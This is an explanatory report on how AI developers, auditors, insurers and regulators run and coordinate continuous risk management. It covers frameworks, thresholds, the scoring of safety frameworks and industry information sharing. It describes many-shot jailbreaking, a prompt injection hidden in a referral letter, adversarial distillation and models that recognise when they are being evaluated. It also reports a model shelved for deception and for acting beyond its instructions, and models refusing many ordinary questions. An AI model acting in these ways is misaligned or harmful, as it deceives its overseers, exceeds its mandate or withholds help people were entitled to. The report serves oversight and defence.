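# Continuous risk management for AI developers: how labs, auditors, insurers and regulators coordinate by sector and by issue

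## What continuous risk management is and who takes part

In continuous risk management, an organisation running an uncertain or dangerous activity identifies what could go wrong, assesses how likely and how bad it would be, controls the risk, monitors what happens, and repeats the process using what it has learned. Airlines, banks and chemical plants have worked this way for decades. AI developers, the companies that train AI models, started recently. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 of them had published safety frameworks by late 2025. These policies tie particular capabilities or findings to particular safeguards.

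A developer has only part of the information it needs to manage risk continuously. Deployers, such as the hospitals and banks that use its models, have other parts, as do rival developers, auditors, insurers and public agencies. Much of the difficulty is in sharing this information while someone can still act on it.

### Hazard, risk, control and residual risk

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft the letters patients take home, with a list of their medicines and doses. The hazard, or potential source of harm, is that the model sometimes writes a wrong dose. The risk depends on how often that happens and how badly it harms the patient. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk similarly, as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude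 of its consequences.

ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard *Risk management* (2018), defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers good effects as well as bad ones. However, an organisation can meet its objectives without keeping the public safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) therefore follows the steps of ISO 31000 but gives priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

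A control is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. In the hospital, the control is a pharmacist who reads every letter before it goes out. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place. If the model drafts 10,000 letters a month and gets a dose wrong in one of every 1,000, and the pharmacist catches nine in ten of these errors, an average of one error a month reaches patients. The developer then releases a better version that makes half as many errors. Because the pharmacist now sees mistakes less often, she reads less closely and catches only seven in ten. An average of 1.5 errors a month now reach patients, so the residual risk has risen by half even though the model has improved. These figures are illustrative, but ISO 31000 similarly warns that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

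### The steps of the cycle

ISO 31000 starts with scope, context and criteria. Here the hospital decides which letters the model may draft, who could be harmed, and how many wrong doses would be too many. Risk assessment follows, in three parts. In identification, the hospital lists what could go wrong. In analysis, it estimates the likelihood and consequences of each item. In evaluation, it compares those estimates with the criteria to decide whether it can accept the risk. If it cannot, it moves on to treatment, which means choosing and implementing controls. Monitoring, record-keeping and consultation continue throughout. Monitoring makes the process a cycle, because when the pharmacist logs a kind of error that nobody had listed, the hospital goes back to identification.

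ISO 31000 is a guidance standard that developers cannot be certified against, though auditors can use it as a benchmark. By January 2026, ISO had a new edition at the committee-draft stage.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides similar work into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who answers for which risks, how much risk the organisation will tolerate, and how often it will review both.
- **Map:** establish what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect. This should give enough knowledge for a first decision on whether to go ahead at all.
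- **Measure:** test the system before deployment and regularly while it is in operation, and record which risks nobody can measure.
- **Manage:** rank the risks, respond to them and recover when something goes wrong.

The Govern function applies throughout the other three, and users can perform the functions in any order. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, unless a law or sector rule already sets the level. NIST is now revising the framework.

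Neither document covers how to carry out the steps for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the standards bodies wrote most AI-specific risk standards for narrow systems, which do one job. A frontier model has no single intended use from which a developer could start listing hazards. They also find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

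### Why one check before release is not enough

The hospital's model could pass every test on the day it goes into service and still become dangerous later. The developer may update it, as in the example above. Nurses who like its letters may start asking it which patient to see first, a task nobody tested it on. An attacker may hide an instruction in a referral letter that the model reads. Or the hospital may connect the model to its prescribing system, so that a wrong dose goes to the pharmacy as an order instead of staying in a draft.

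In the last case the model has not changed. Ziosi and colleagues note that the capabilities of frontier systems depend on prompting, on the tools people attach to them and on the other systems they interact with. A test result therefore describes a model in one particular setup. NIST adds that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use, and that some risks lie dormant early in a system's life and grow later.

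Repeating the laboratory test more often would not solve this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a summary of the international scientific assessment of the same name, reports that models are learning to distinguish safety evaluations from real deployment. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a hundred tests may all have the same error. Evidence from actual use is therefore needed, and the developer often does not have it.

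The EU AI Act requires continuous risk management for high-risk AI systems, but the requirement does not yet apply. Article 9, in the current text on the European Commission's website, calls for a "continuous iterative process" that lasts from a system's design to its retirement. The provider, the Act's term for the company that puts the system on the market, must identify known and foreseeable risks, estimate them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, evaluate further risks found in data gathered after release, and adopt measures against the risks. It must also judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

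The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives new start dates for the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products covered by other EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Annex III rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed the delay because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that set out what companies should do and what authorities should check.

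Article 9 is also narrower than its wording suggests. It covers high-risk systems. General-purpose models fall under separate rules, which took effect in August 2025 and which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Article 9 also concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or development or by supplying technical information, which largely excludes the pharmacist's fading attention.

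### Why one company cannot close the cycle

Developers' incentives are part of the problem. Murray (2025) observes in *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* that if a terrorist builds a bioweapon with the help of an AI system, society bears the harm and the developer does not. A company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such an event, however well it runs its internal process.

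Developers can also learn from one another. They train their models by similar methods and on overlapping data, so a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work on others. How often this happens varies, but a developer that hears of a trick early can test for it before an attacker tries it. Incidents also show how and where safeguards fail. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that developers who share what they know about risks can design better safety practices, for example by updating their safety frameworks when another company finds a new danger.

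Deployers see how the model performs in use. According to NIST, developers often lack information about how others may use their AI system, while deployers may not realise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. For example, a hospital may know that wrong doses are especially common in letters for children, and the developer may know that the model handles decimal points badly, but either fact looks minor without the other.

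An EU amending law of July 2026, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers one direction of this exchange, from the original provider of an AI system to a company that turns it into a high-risk one. The provider must tell the company about known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a conversion. Information about what then goes wrong in the hospital has to go back to the provider.

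### The actors

| Actor | What it knows | What it wants | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | How they trained and tested the model; attacks on their own services | Sales, early release, secrecy for valuable methods, no scandal | Terms of use; they can change the model or cut off access |
| Deployers | How staff and customers use the model; failures in practice | A reliable product and little liability | Contract terms, if they are large enough to bargain |
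| Auditors and evaluators | What tests and documents show, often across several companies | Fees, access and a name for accuracy | Little beyond their contract; they can withhold approval |
| Insurers | Claims and losses across many customers | Premiums that exceed payouts | Conditions of cover; they can raise the price or refuse |
| Public agencies | Reports from many companies, and sometimes secret intelligence | Public safety, usually alongside economic growth | Whatever the law allows, from nothing to withdrawal of a product |

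Auditors and evaluators both provide assurance, a term from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, a process or an organisation. An evaluator typically tests what a model can do, while an auditor checks whether a company follows the rules or promises that apply to it. Either may rely on income from the company it examines, which creates an incentive to be lenient.

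Insurers have a financial incentive to prevent the losses they cover. That incentive does not extend to harm that no one can claim for or that is too large for any policy.

Public agencies differ widely in their powers. NIST publishes voluntary guidance. According to the Future of Life Institute's listing of the EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 let the European Commission request documents from providers of general-purpose models, conduct its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Even an agency with these powers has to know which documents to request.

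Hardly any of these actors both knows about a failure and can correct it. The hospital sees the wrong doses, but only the developer, which doesn't see them, can retrain the model.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People often call any transfer of safety information between these actors "reporting". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, separates three activities in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

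| | Purpose | Timing | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Collective learning and prevention | Continuous | Among developers, researchers, governments and civil society |
| Incident reporting | Awareness and oversight by an authority | After an incident, within a set period | One way, usually from industry to the authority |
| Incident response | Containing the harm and repairing the damage | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Back and forth between internal teams and affected parties |

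Suppose the hidden instruction in the referral letter works, and a patient takes ten times the proper dose. The hospital responds by switching off the drafting tool and phoning everyone who received a letter that week, while the developer responds by blocking the attack. Whichever company the law names reports the incident by formally notifying a regulator. The developer shares information by describing the attack to its competitors so that they can test their own models.

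Developers can share information about an event even if it harmed no one. If the pharmacist had caught the dose, the event would have been a near miss, and many definitions would not have counted it as reportable. Other developers could still have learned the same lesson from it.

The Forum warns against rules that would require a company to file a report because it shared a warning. This worry is reasonable, since a company's lawyers would then advise it not to share warnings. The Forum also warns against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. However, its members would have to meet those deadlines, and a regulator trying to stop a spreading harm may prefer an incomplete notice today to a complete one next month. The Forum's third caution, that a duty to report is no substitute for the ability to respond, is harder to dispute, because notifying a regulator does not itself undo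 any harm.

### Coordination by sector and by issue

Coordination by sector brings together the organisations in one industry and those that oversee it, such as hospitals, medical device makers, their insurers and the medical regulator. Coordination by issue brings together whoever, in any industry, can act on one kind of hazard, such as software flaws or help with biological weapons.

The UK government has favoured a sector-based approach. It set out five shared principles for AI and left existing regulators to interpret them in their own fields, reasoning that the risk depends on the context of use. The EU began with one set of requirements for all high-risk systems but has since allowed for differences between sectors. Its July 2026 amendments allow limits on Article 9 duties where a sector's product law protects people at least as well, and the Commission must specify those cases by 2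 August 2027. Developers share information with each other by issue. The March 2025 agreement described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern across industries.

A medical regulator knows which drugs are harmless at ten times the intended dose and which are fatal. It already has inspectors, and hospitals know whom to call. But it is likely to miss a common-cause failure, in which one shared fault produces failures in many places at once. If the trick that altered the patient's letter also alters payment instructions at a bank, the medical regulator will record a medication error and the financial regulator a fraud, and neither will have reason to compare them. Some hazards don't belong to any sector, such as a person at home asking a chatbot for help with a pathogen.

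A group organised around hidden instructions would recognise that both cases are the same attack and report it to the developers, who can fix it. But it would be poor at judging which consequences matter most and would overlook harms that involve no flaw in the model. For example, when a pharmacist stops reading closely after an upgrade, the problem is one of hospital staffing and routine, and the people who understand it work in medicine.

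### Which disciplines to borrow from

In April 2025, Murray complained that AI companies were reinventing risk management. He identified four features of AI risk that no other single field combines, and for each he named a discipline that has dealt with it.

AI risk changes fast, so Murray looks to finance, where a trading floor can lose millions in seconds. Financial institutions give each type of risk a single owner and have the owners meet as a committee. AI risk also usually involves an adversary, so he draws on cybersecurity's FAIR method, which analyses the attacker's strength separately from the strength of the defences. Because AI risk ranges from harmful images to bioweapons, he also draws on enterprise risk management, which handles everything from lawsuits to broken supply chains. It has internal and external audit teams look independently for the same deficiencies. Finally, the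 harm from AI falls on society, so he turns to environmental risk assessment, which has experience with societal harm and with weighing different kinds of harm and evidence together.

Risk management in other fields matches AI better in some respects than in others. Murray sets nuclear power aside because its technology changes slowly, but Ziosi and colleagues cite two recent proposals that adapt nuclear and aviation methods to AI. They can both be right, because engineers can still use a procedure for tracing how one failure leads to another after the technology changes, as long as they put new failure rates into it. The environmental comparison has a different weakness. A fuller assessment of harm to society does not give a company a reason to pay for preventing it. Liability, regulation or a price on the harm is needed for that.

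Apart from external audit, the techniques on Murray's list are also used mainly within one organisation. A developer could appoint risk owners, model its attackers and weigh every type of harm, and still need the hospital to tell it about the wrong doses.

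## How a developer runs the cycle

A developer that starts assessing risk a few weeks before a release has little time to act on what it finds. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) therefore proposes doing most of the work before the final training run. A developer can list the risks, decide how much risk to accept and choose safeguards before the model is finished. It can also use scaling laws, formulas that relate performance to the computing power and data used in training, to predict roughly how capable the model will be. Strong security takes a long time to build, which is another reason to start early. Testing the model and searching for unexpected risks have to wait until the model exists, when commercial pressure to release is strongest.

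### Finding the risks

A developer starts identifying risks with published lists of AI risks. Under this method, it may leave out a listed risk only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it must record why. Testers inside and outside the company then look for unlisted risks through open-ended red teaming, in which they probe the model without a fixed set of harms in mind.

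Campos and colleagues give long prompts as an example of what such testing can find. Once users can paste whole textbooks into a prompt, a model could help with a biological weapon even if it didn't learn the relevant facts in training. A developer that had assumed otherwise has to redo its estimate.

For each serious risk, the developer then builds a risk model, which sets out the chain of steps from what the AI model can do to the harm. Nuclear engineers analyze such chains using fault trees, which start with an accident and trace back the failures that could cause it, and event trees, which start with one failure and follow what could happen next. An AI risk model might begin with a criminal group using the AI model to find software flaws and end with a company losing its data. The developer can then estimate each step separately and see where a safeguard could break the chain.

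Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and tend to do. They address less systematically who has access to a model and what it is connected to. The danger at the hospital came from such a connection, between its drafting tool and its prescribing system. Past incidents only partly fill this gap. Incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that attracted publicity, and they cannot include kinds of accident that have not happened yet.

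### Thresholds, with a worked example

Next the developer sets its risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. The US aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI too, through a democratic process. Until then, they want each developer to choose and document its own. As of early 2025, none had done so in the form they recommend.

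Because no test directly measures the yearly probability of disaster, the developer needs two kinds of substitute. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on hacking exercises. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safeguards) that succeed. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet a minimum standard.

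In the paper's fictional example, a developer must maintain "security level 3" against theft of its model if the model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. This is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

A simple risk model shows how these numbers depend on one another. Suppose criminals must first steal the AI model and then use it in an attack that costs $500 million. The probabilities below are invented.

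| Situation | Chance of theft in a year | Chance that the thieves then cause the damage | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 40%, basic security | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Score of 60%, basic security | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Score of 60%, security level 3 | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Score of 75%, security level 3 | 8% | 15% | 1.2% |

At a score of 40%, basic security is enough. At 60%, the risk is twice the tolerance, and the developer has to reduce the chance of theft to 10% or less, which Level 3 security does. The tolerance and the capability together therefore determine how strong the control must be. The last row could describe the same model a few months later, after someone has built better software tools around it. Its score has risen and the risk is above 1% again, so the developer needs stronger security even though it has not retrained the model.

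Campos and colleagues say that a developer must pause development if it cannot reach the required strength, and resume only when it can. They add that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice a developer controls its risk mostly by limiting how capable its models become.

Three kinds of control need an indicator: security against theft, protection against misuse by customers, and assurance processes, which supply positive evidence that a model capable of serious harm will not cause it. Researchers might, for example, measure how much of a model's internal workings they can explain. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for a large language model.

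### Where the numbers come from

Estimating real probabilities is harder than calculating with invented ones. Campos and colleagues suggest using structured surveys of experts. A developer might ask experts which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large US company rose by ten percentage points. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links between capability and risk remain hard to establish.

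Ziosi and colleagues explain much of why risk is hard to estimate. A test covers only one setup, so it can underestimate what a model can do when later users give it more attempts or computing time. Even an accurate score measures what the model can do, not how often people will use it to cause harm. Evidence about safeguards is even more limited, since many are new and some have no record of use in real conditions. Developers also have little guidance on combining test scores, usage data and incident reports into one estimate.

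An estimate such as 0.8% can therefore look more precise than it is. It is still useful because the developer has to write down the chance of theft it expects, 8%, and a security specialist can then dispute that number.

Most developers avoid the problem by tying safeguards to capabilities alone. Ziosi and colleagues object that these safeguards then have no clear connection to a particular harm, so it is hard to say whether they are sufficient. Some developers also assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as competitors' models. If every company does this, each release can seem to add little risk while the total keeps rising. But a developer that respects a fixed limit instead may lose business to one that does not.

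The review sorts its open problems by type, which helps in deciding who should act. Scientists lack consensus on how to keep capability tests valid as models improve, so that problem needs research. Weak incentives to monitor models after release reflect a failure to apply existing knowledge, and the review assigns that problem to developers, deployers, regulators and standards bodies.

### Release, monitoring and reassessment

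Before release, the developer compares the residual risk with its risk tolerance. It can then release the model, restrict access, add safeguards or wait. Campos and colleagues want senior managers to follow clear rules for this decision. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for a safety margin, partly because tests can underestimate what a model can do.

Measurement has to continue after release, and it should start well before. An aircraft endangers people only once it flies, but an AI system could cause harm during training or while employees use it. The developer should therefore repeat its tests at fixed intervals and whenever training has used a set amount of additional computing power. Several kinds of event should reopen the assessment:

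- A capability score crosses its threshold, or a safeguard's measured strength falls below the minimum.
- New tools, prompting methods or further training make an existing model more capable.
- Testers or users discover a route to harm that the risk model left out.
- Conditions outside the company change, for example because more criminals start using language models.
- Real incidents show that the original estimate was too optimistic.

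The developer keeps a risk register that lists each risk's owner, level before and after controls, paired indicators and planned work. When a figure changes, employees can look up which safeguards depended on it.

### Who decides and who checks

The people who build a model usually want to release it, so someone else has to challenge their estimate of its risk. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) takes an arrangement that became popular in banking after the 2007–2008 financial crisis and adapts it for AI companies.

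- **First line:** the research and product teams, which build the model and run its controls. The executive in charge of research or product development is ultimately responsible.
- **Second line:** risk managers and compliance staff, who advise the first line, monitor its work and challenge it. A chief risk officer is accountable for the process.
- **Third line:** internal audit, which checks the other two and is independent of management.

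In the Cybench example, the engineers protect the model against theft, the risk managers question whether the 8% figure is believable, and the internal auditors check whether anyone tested the security and whether the risk managers could object.

The chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. The head of internal audit reports directly to the board's audit committee. This separate route matters because non-executive directors work part-time and otherwise depend on what the executives choose to tell them.

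Critics of the three lines model say that risk managers often sit too close to the people pursuing profit, lack the expertise to challenge them, and see only what the first line shows them. With several groups in charge, each may also assume that another has dealt with a problem. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation used the three lines, yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. Schuett's case for the model rests mainly on the plausible argument that some ineffective practices will go unnoticed unless it is somebody's job to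 look for them.

### What outsiders receive and supply

Each step produces information that people outside the company could use. Each also needs information that the developer cannot produce alone.

| Step | Useful to outsiders | Needed from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The list of risks, with reasons for leaving any out | Incidents at other companies; findings of independent testers |
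| Risk models and testing | Scenarios and test results, without dangerous detail | Specialists' estimates; knowledge of what attackers can do |
| Thresholds | The tolerance and the paired indicators | A public judgment about how much risk is acceptable |
| Safeguards | Measured strength; weaknesses that other developers may share | Independent attempts to defeat them; attacks seen elsewhere |
| Release decision | The reasons and the estimated residual risk | A check on the evidence by people with no stake in the launch |
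| Monitoring | New kinds of misuse; changes in how people use the model | Deployers' reports of failures and harm |

Monitoring depends most on outsiders, because deployers see the model in use. Ziosi and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have released summary statistics on usage, but that disclosure is generally limited and deployers' records follow no common standard.

### What developers commit to in their frameworks

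Outsiders can learn how a developer intends to run its cycle mainly from its published framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from the method of Campos and colleagues. Risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance each counted for 25% of the total. A framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary treatment) on each criterion, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

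Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. One criterion covered sharing information with industry peers and government bodies.

| Company | Total score | Sharing with peers and governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 75% |
| xAI | 16% | 25% |
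| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 25% |

Anthropic earned its 90% by saying what it would share and with whom. For example, it said it would tell the US government if a model needed more than its second tier of safeguards. OpenAI mentioned working with government and industry but did not specify what it would share. The total scores barely reflect information sharing, because this criterion makes up a third of the transparency score, which is 5% of governance, and so contributes about 0.4% of the total.

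Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to proceed with a model. They did much worse on independent checks. Seven scored zero on internal audit, eight scored zero on having an executive risk officer, and none of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. No company stated a risk tolerance that combined the probability and severity of harm.

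A company that adopted its peers' best commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new science. The gap between that combined score and the median was widest in governance, where banks and airlines offer established examples to follow, and narrowest in risk analysis, where the methods may not yet exist.

These scores rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The scorers also had a stake in the method they used, because they did the work at SaferAI, the organisation behind the method of Campos and colleagues. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scorers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.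 Other rankings, which count evidence beyond the frameworks, place Google DeepMind above Meta.

Developers also have a reason to keep their commitments vague, because precise ones are easier to violate. California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework.

The scores describe frameworks as they stood in 2025, and developers revise them:

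- **Anthropic:** the scorers assessed version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause on its own if safeguards fell short. Anthropic published a long explanation of the change.
- **OpenAI:** it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.
- **Google DeepMind:** version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, allows the company to weigh risk relative to competitors when deciding on deployment. Version 2.0 had no such provision. The new version also no longer names the internal bodies that review decisions.
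- **xAI:** in August 2025 it replaced "would" with "may" in several places and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

Stelling and colleagues point out that unless a developer publishes an explanation, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the release would not go ahead, the company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for instructions. The model was expected to be much better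 than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A model that works alone for longer has more opportunity to exceed its instructions before anyone notices.

The cycle worked as intended in this case. The developer tested a model, compared the results with a standard and gave up a planned launch. The frameworks offer few measurable limits for this kind of risk. Deception and overreach are tendencies, so a capability score like the one in the Cybench example would not reveal them. In the 2025 scoring, the median for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. OpenAI had the highest score, 30%, but its framework described the behaviour OpenAI wanted from a model without giving measurable thresholds, so a reader could not have worked out how much deception would block a release.

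Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI had announced the decision and see whether the model went on sale in October, but they could not repeat the tests without access to the model. To judge the decision, they would also need the results, the standard and the date OpenAI set it. If OpenAI set the standard before seeing the results, then its process constrained the company. OpenAI could have made the same announcement if managers had chosen the standard after seeing the results, but the announcement would then be weaker evidence that the process would stop the next unsafe model.

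Who made the decision also matters. Under the OpenAI framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides and can do so without the group, and the board can reverse the decision. A stop that the board imposed against management's wishes would be stronger evidence that the checks work than a stop that management chose.

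A developer that cancels a release still has the model. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe internally as well as after release, so the reassessment should cover which employees can run the model and what systems it can reach. Other developers would need to know whether a training method they also use caused the deception, and which tests exposed it.

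## How developers share warnings with each other

OpenAI could already use a private channel to tell competitors what made GPT-6.1 Astra deceptive. In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange safety information about frontier models. In June 2026 the Forum's executive director listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The agreement is voluntary, so each company decides what to tell the others.

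### What the Frontier Model Forum agreement covers

The Forum spent about a year settling the terms with its members' technical experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data.
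- **Threats:** attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, including who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

Some cases are hard to classify, such as a model's tendency to deceive, which is neither an attack on the model nor quite a capability. OpenAI could reasonably call this tendency a weakness that compromises safety, but it could also decide that the agreement does not cover it.

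The Frontier Model Forum has described only in outline how companies share warnings. Suppose engineers at one company find a jailbreak that gets their model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If the company decides to share it, it sends a warning through a confidential system that the Forum designed to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Safety teams at the other companies can then try the jailbreak on their own models and strengthen any safeguard that fails. The system does not send warnings to regulators, because the Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

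The agreement also limits what recipients may do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations, preparing for incidents and generating training data to close a known safety gap. A recipient could therefore train its model to refuse the virus jailbreak, but could not use the same material to improve the model's biology skills. This rule is hard to enforce for capabilities of concern, because an engineer who learns how a competitor's model became good at hacking cannot forget it when working on a commercial product.

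Companies shared some warnings before the agreement existed. The Forum had helped notify researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. One flaw worth sharing was many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic described in April 2024. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model tends to continue the pattern. Anthropic found that the method also worked on models from OpenAI and Meta, and briefed other developers before publishing it.

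### What members have shared so far

In its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

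Neither document gives any figures, and the Forum has not published how many warnings members sent, how many members contributed, how fast the warnings arrived or how many flaws the recipients fixed. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) said the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear, and the update answered only part of that criticism. A working jailbreak has to stay secret, but the number of warnings or the typical time to a fix would be of little use to an attacker. Without such figures, the evidence that the channel works consists of statements by the Forum, which the industry supports.

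The best-documented use of the channel concerns adversarial distillation, which means copying a model's abilities without its owner's permission by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

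In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. Each company sees only the traffic to its own models, so a copier who spreads questions over three services may look like an ordinary heavy user at each. If one company shares the payment details or the pattern of questions that exposed the accounts, the other two can search for the same signs.

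Meserole told Congress that distillation is a safety problem because it copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases its model openly, criminals can use it and no one can block them. That is a real concern, but the three companies also have a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying their products. Their cooperation on distillation is therefore weak evidence that they would share a warning that embarrassed them or cost them a sale.

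### Testing each other's models

A company can warn others only about flaws it has found, but developers can also test each other's models. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in June and July 2025. Each ran its internal tests for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or helping with misuse, on the other's released models. Both relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and published their findings in August.

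Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated much more readily with simulated misuse, including requests related to biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreak tests. On questions designed to provoke false statements, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which kept their errors low but made them less useful.

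A competitor runs tests that the model's owner did not think of or did not run. It has no reason to overlook a bad result, but it does have a reason to exaggerate one. It may also have trained its own models to do well on those tests, which would make comparing the two companies unfair. The exercise covered models that were already on sale, so the results came too late to inform the decision to release them. By the time the findings appeared, OpenAI had replaced its main model with GPT-5.

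Commercial rivalry also affected access. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety evaluations. An agreement made in advance could guarantee such access regardless of relations between the companies.

### How an ISAC passes on a warning

Banks solved much of the practical problem of sharing warnings long before AI companies faced it. In 1998 the US government called on critical industries to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), and financial companies opened theirs, FS-ISAC, in 1999. Banks, insurers and other financial firms pay for it through membership fees.

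Suppose a bank discovers an email that installs malicious software when an employee opens the attachment. The bank reports it to FS-ISAC, either by name or anonymously. Analysts at the center remove details that could identify the bank, check the report, judge how serious it is and add what they know about the attackers. They then send the warning to other members by email, through a private website or as a data feed that members' security software can read. Another bank can then block the attachment before any of its employees open it.

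Anonymity matters because a bank that admits to an attack may frighten its customers and face lawsuits. Anonymity would be harder to provide in the Forum because it has only six companies. A jailbreak's details may reveal whose model it affected, and the other members could often guess who sent the report. The Forum has not said whether it removes senders' names.

The sender also decides how far a warning may spread. ISACs mark this limit with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels used by security teams around the world. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol, whose current version dates from 2022.

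| Label | Who may see the warning |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
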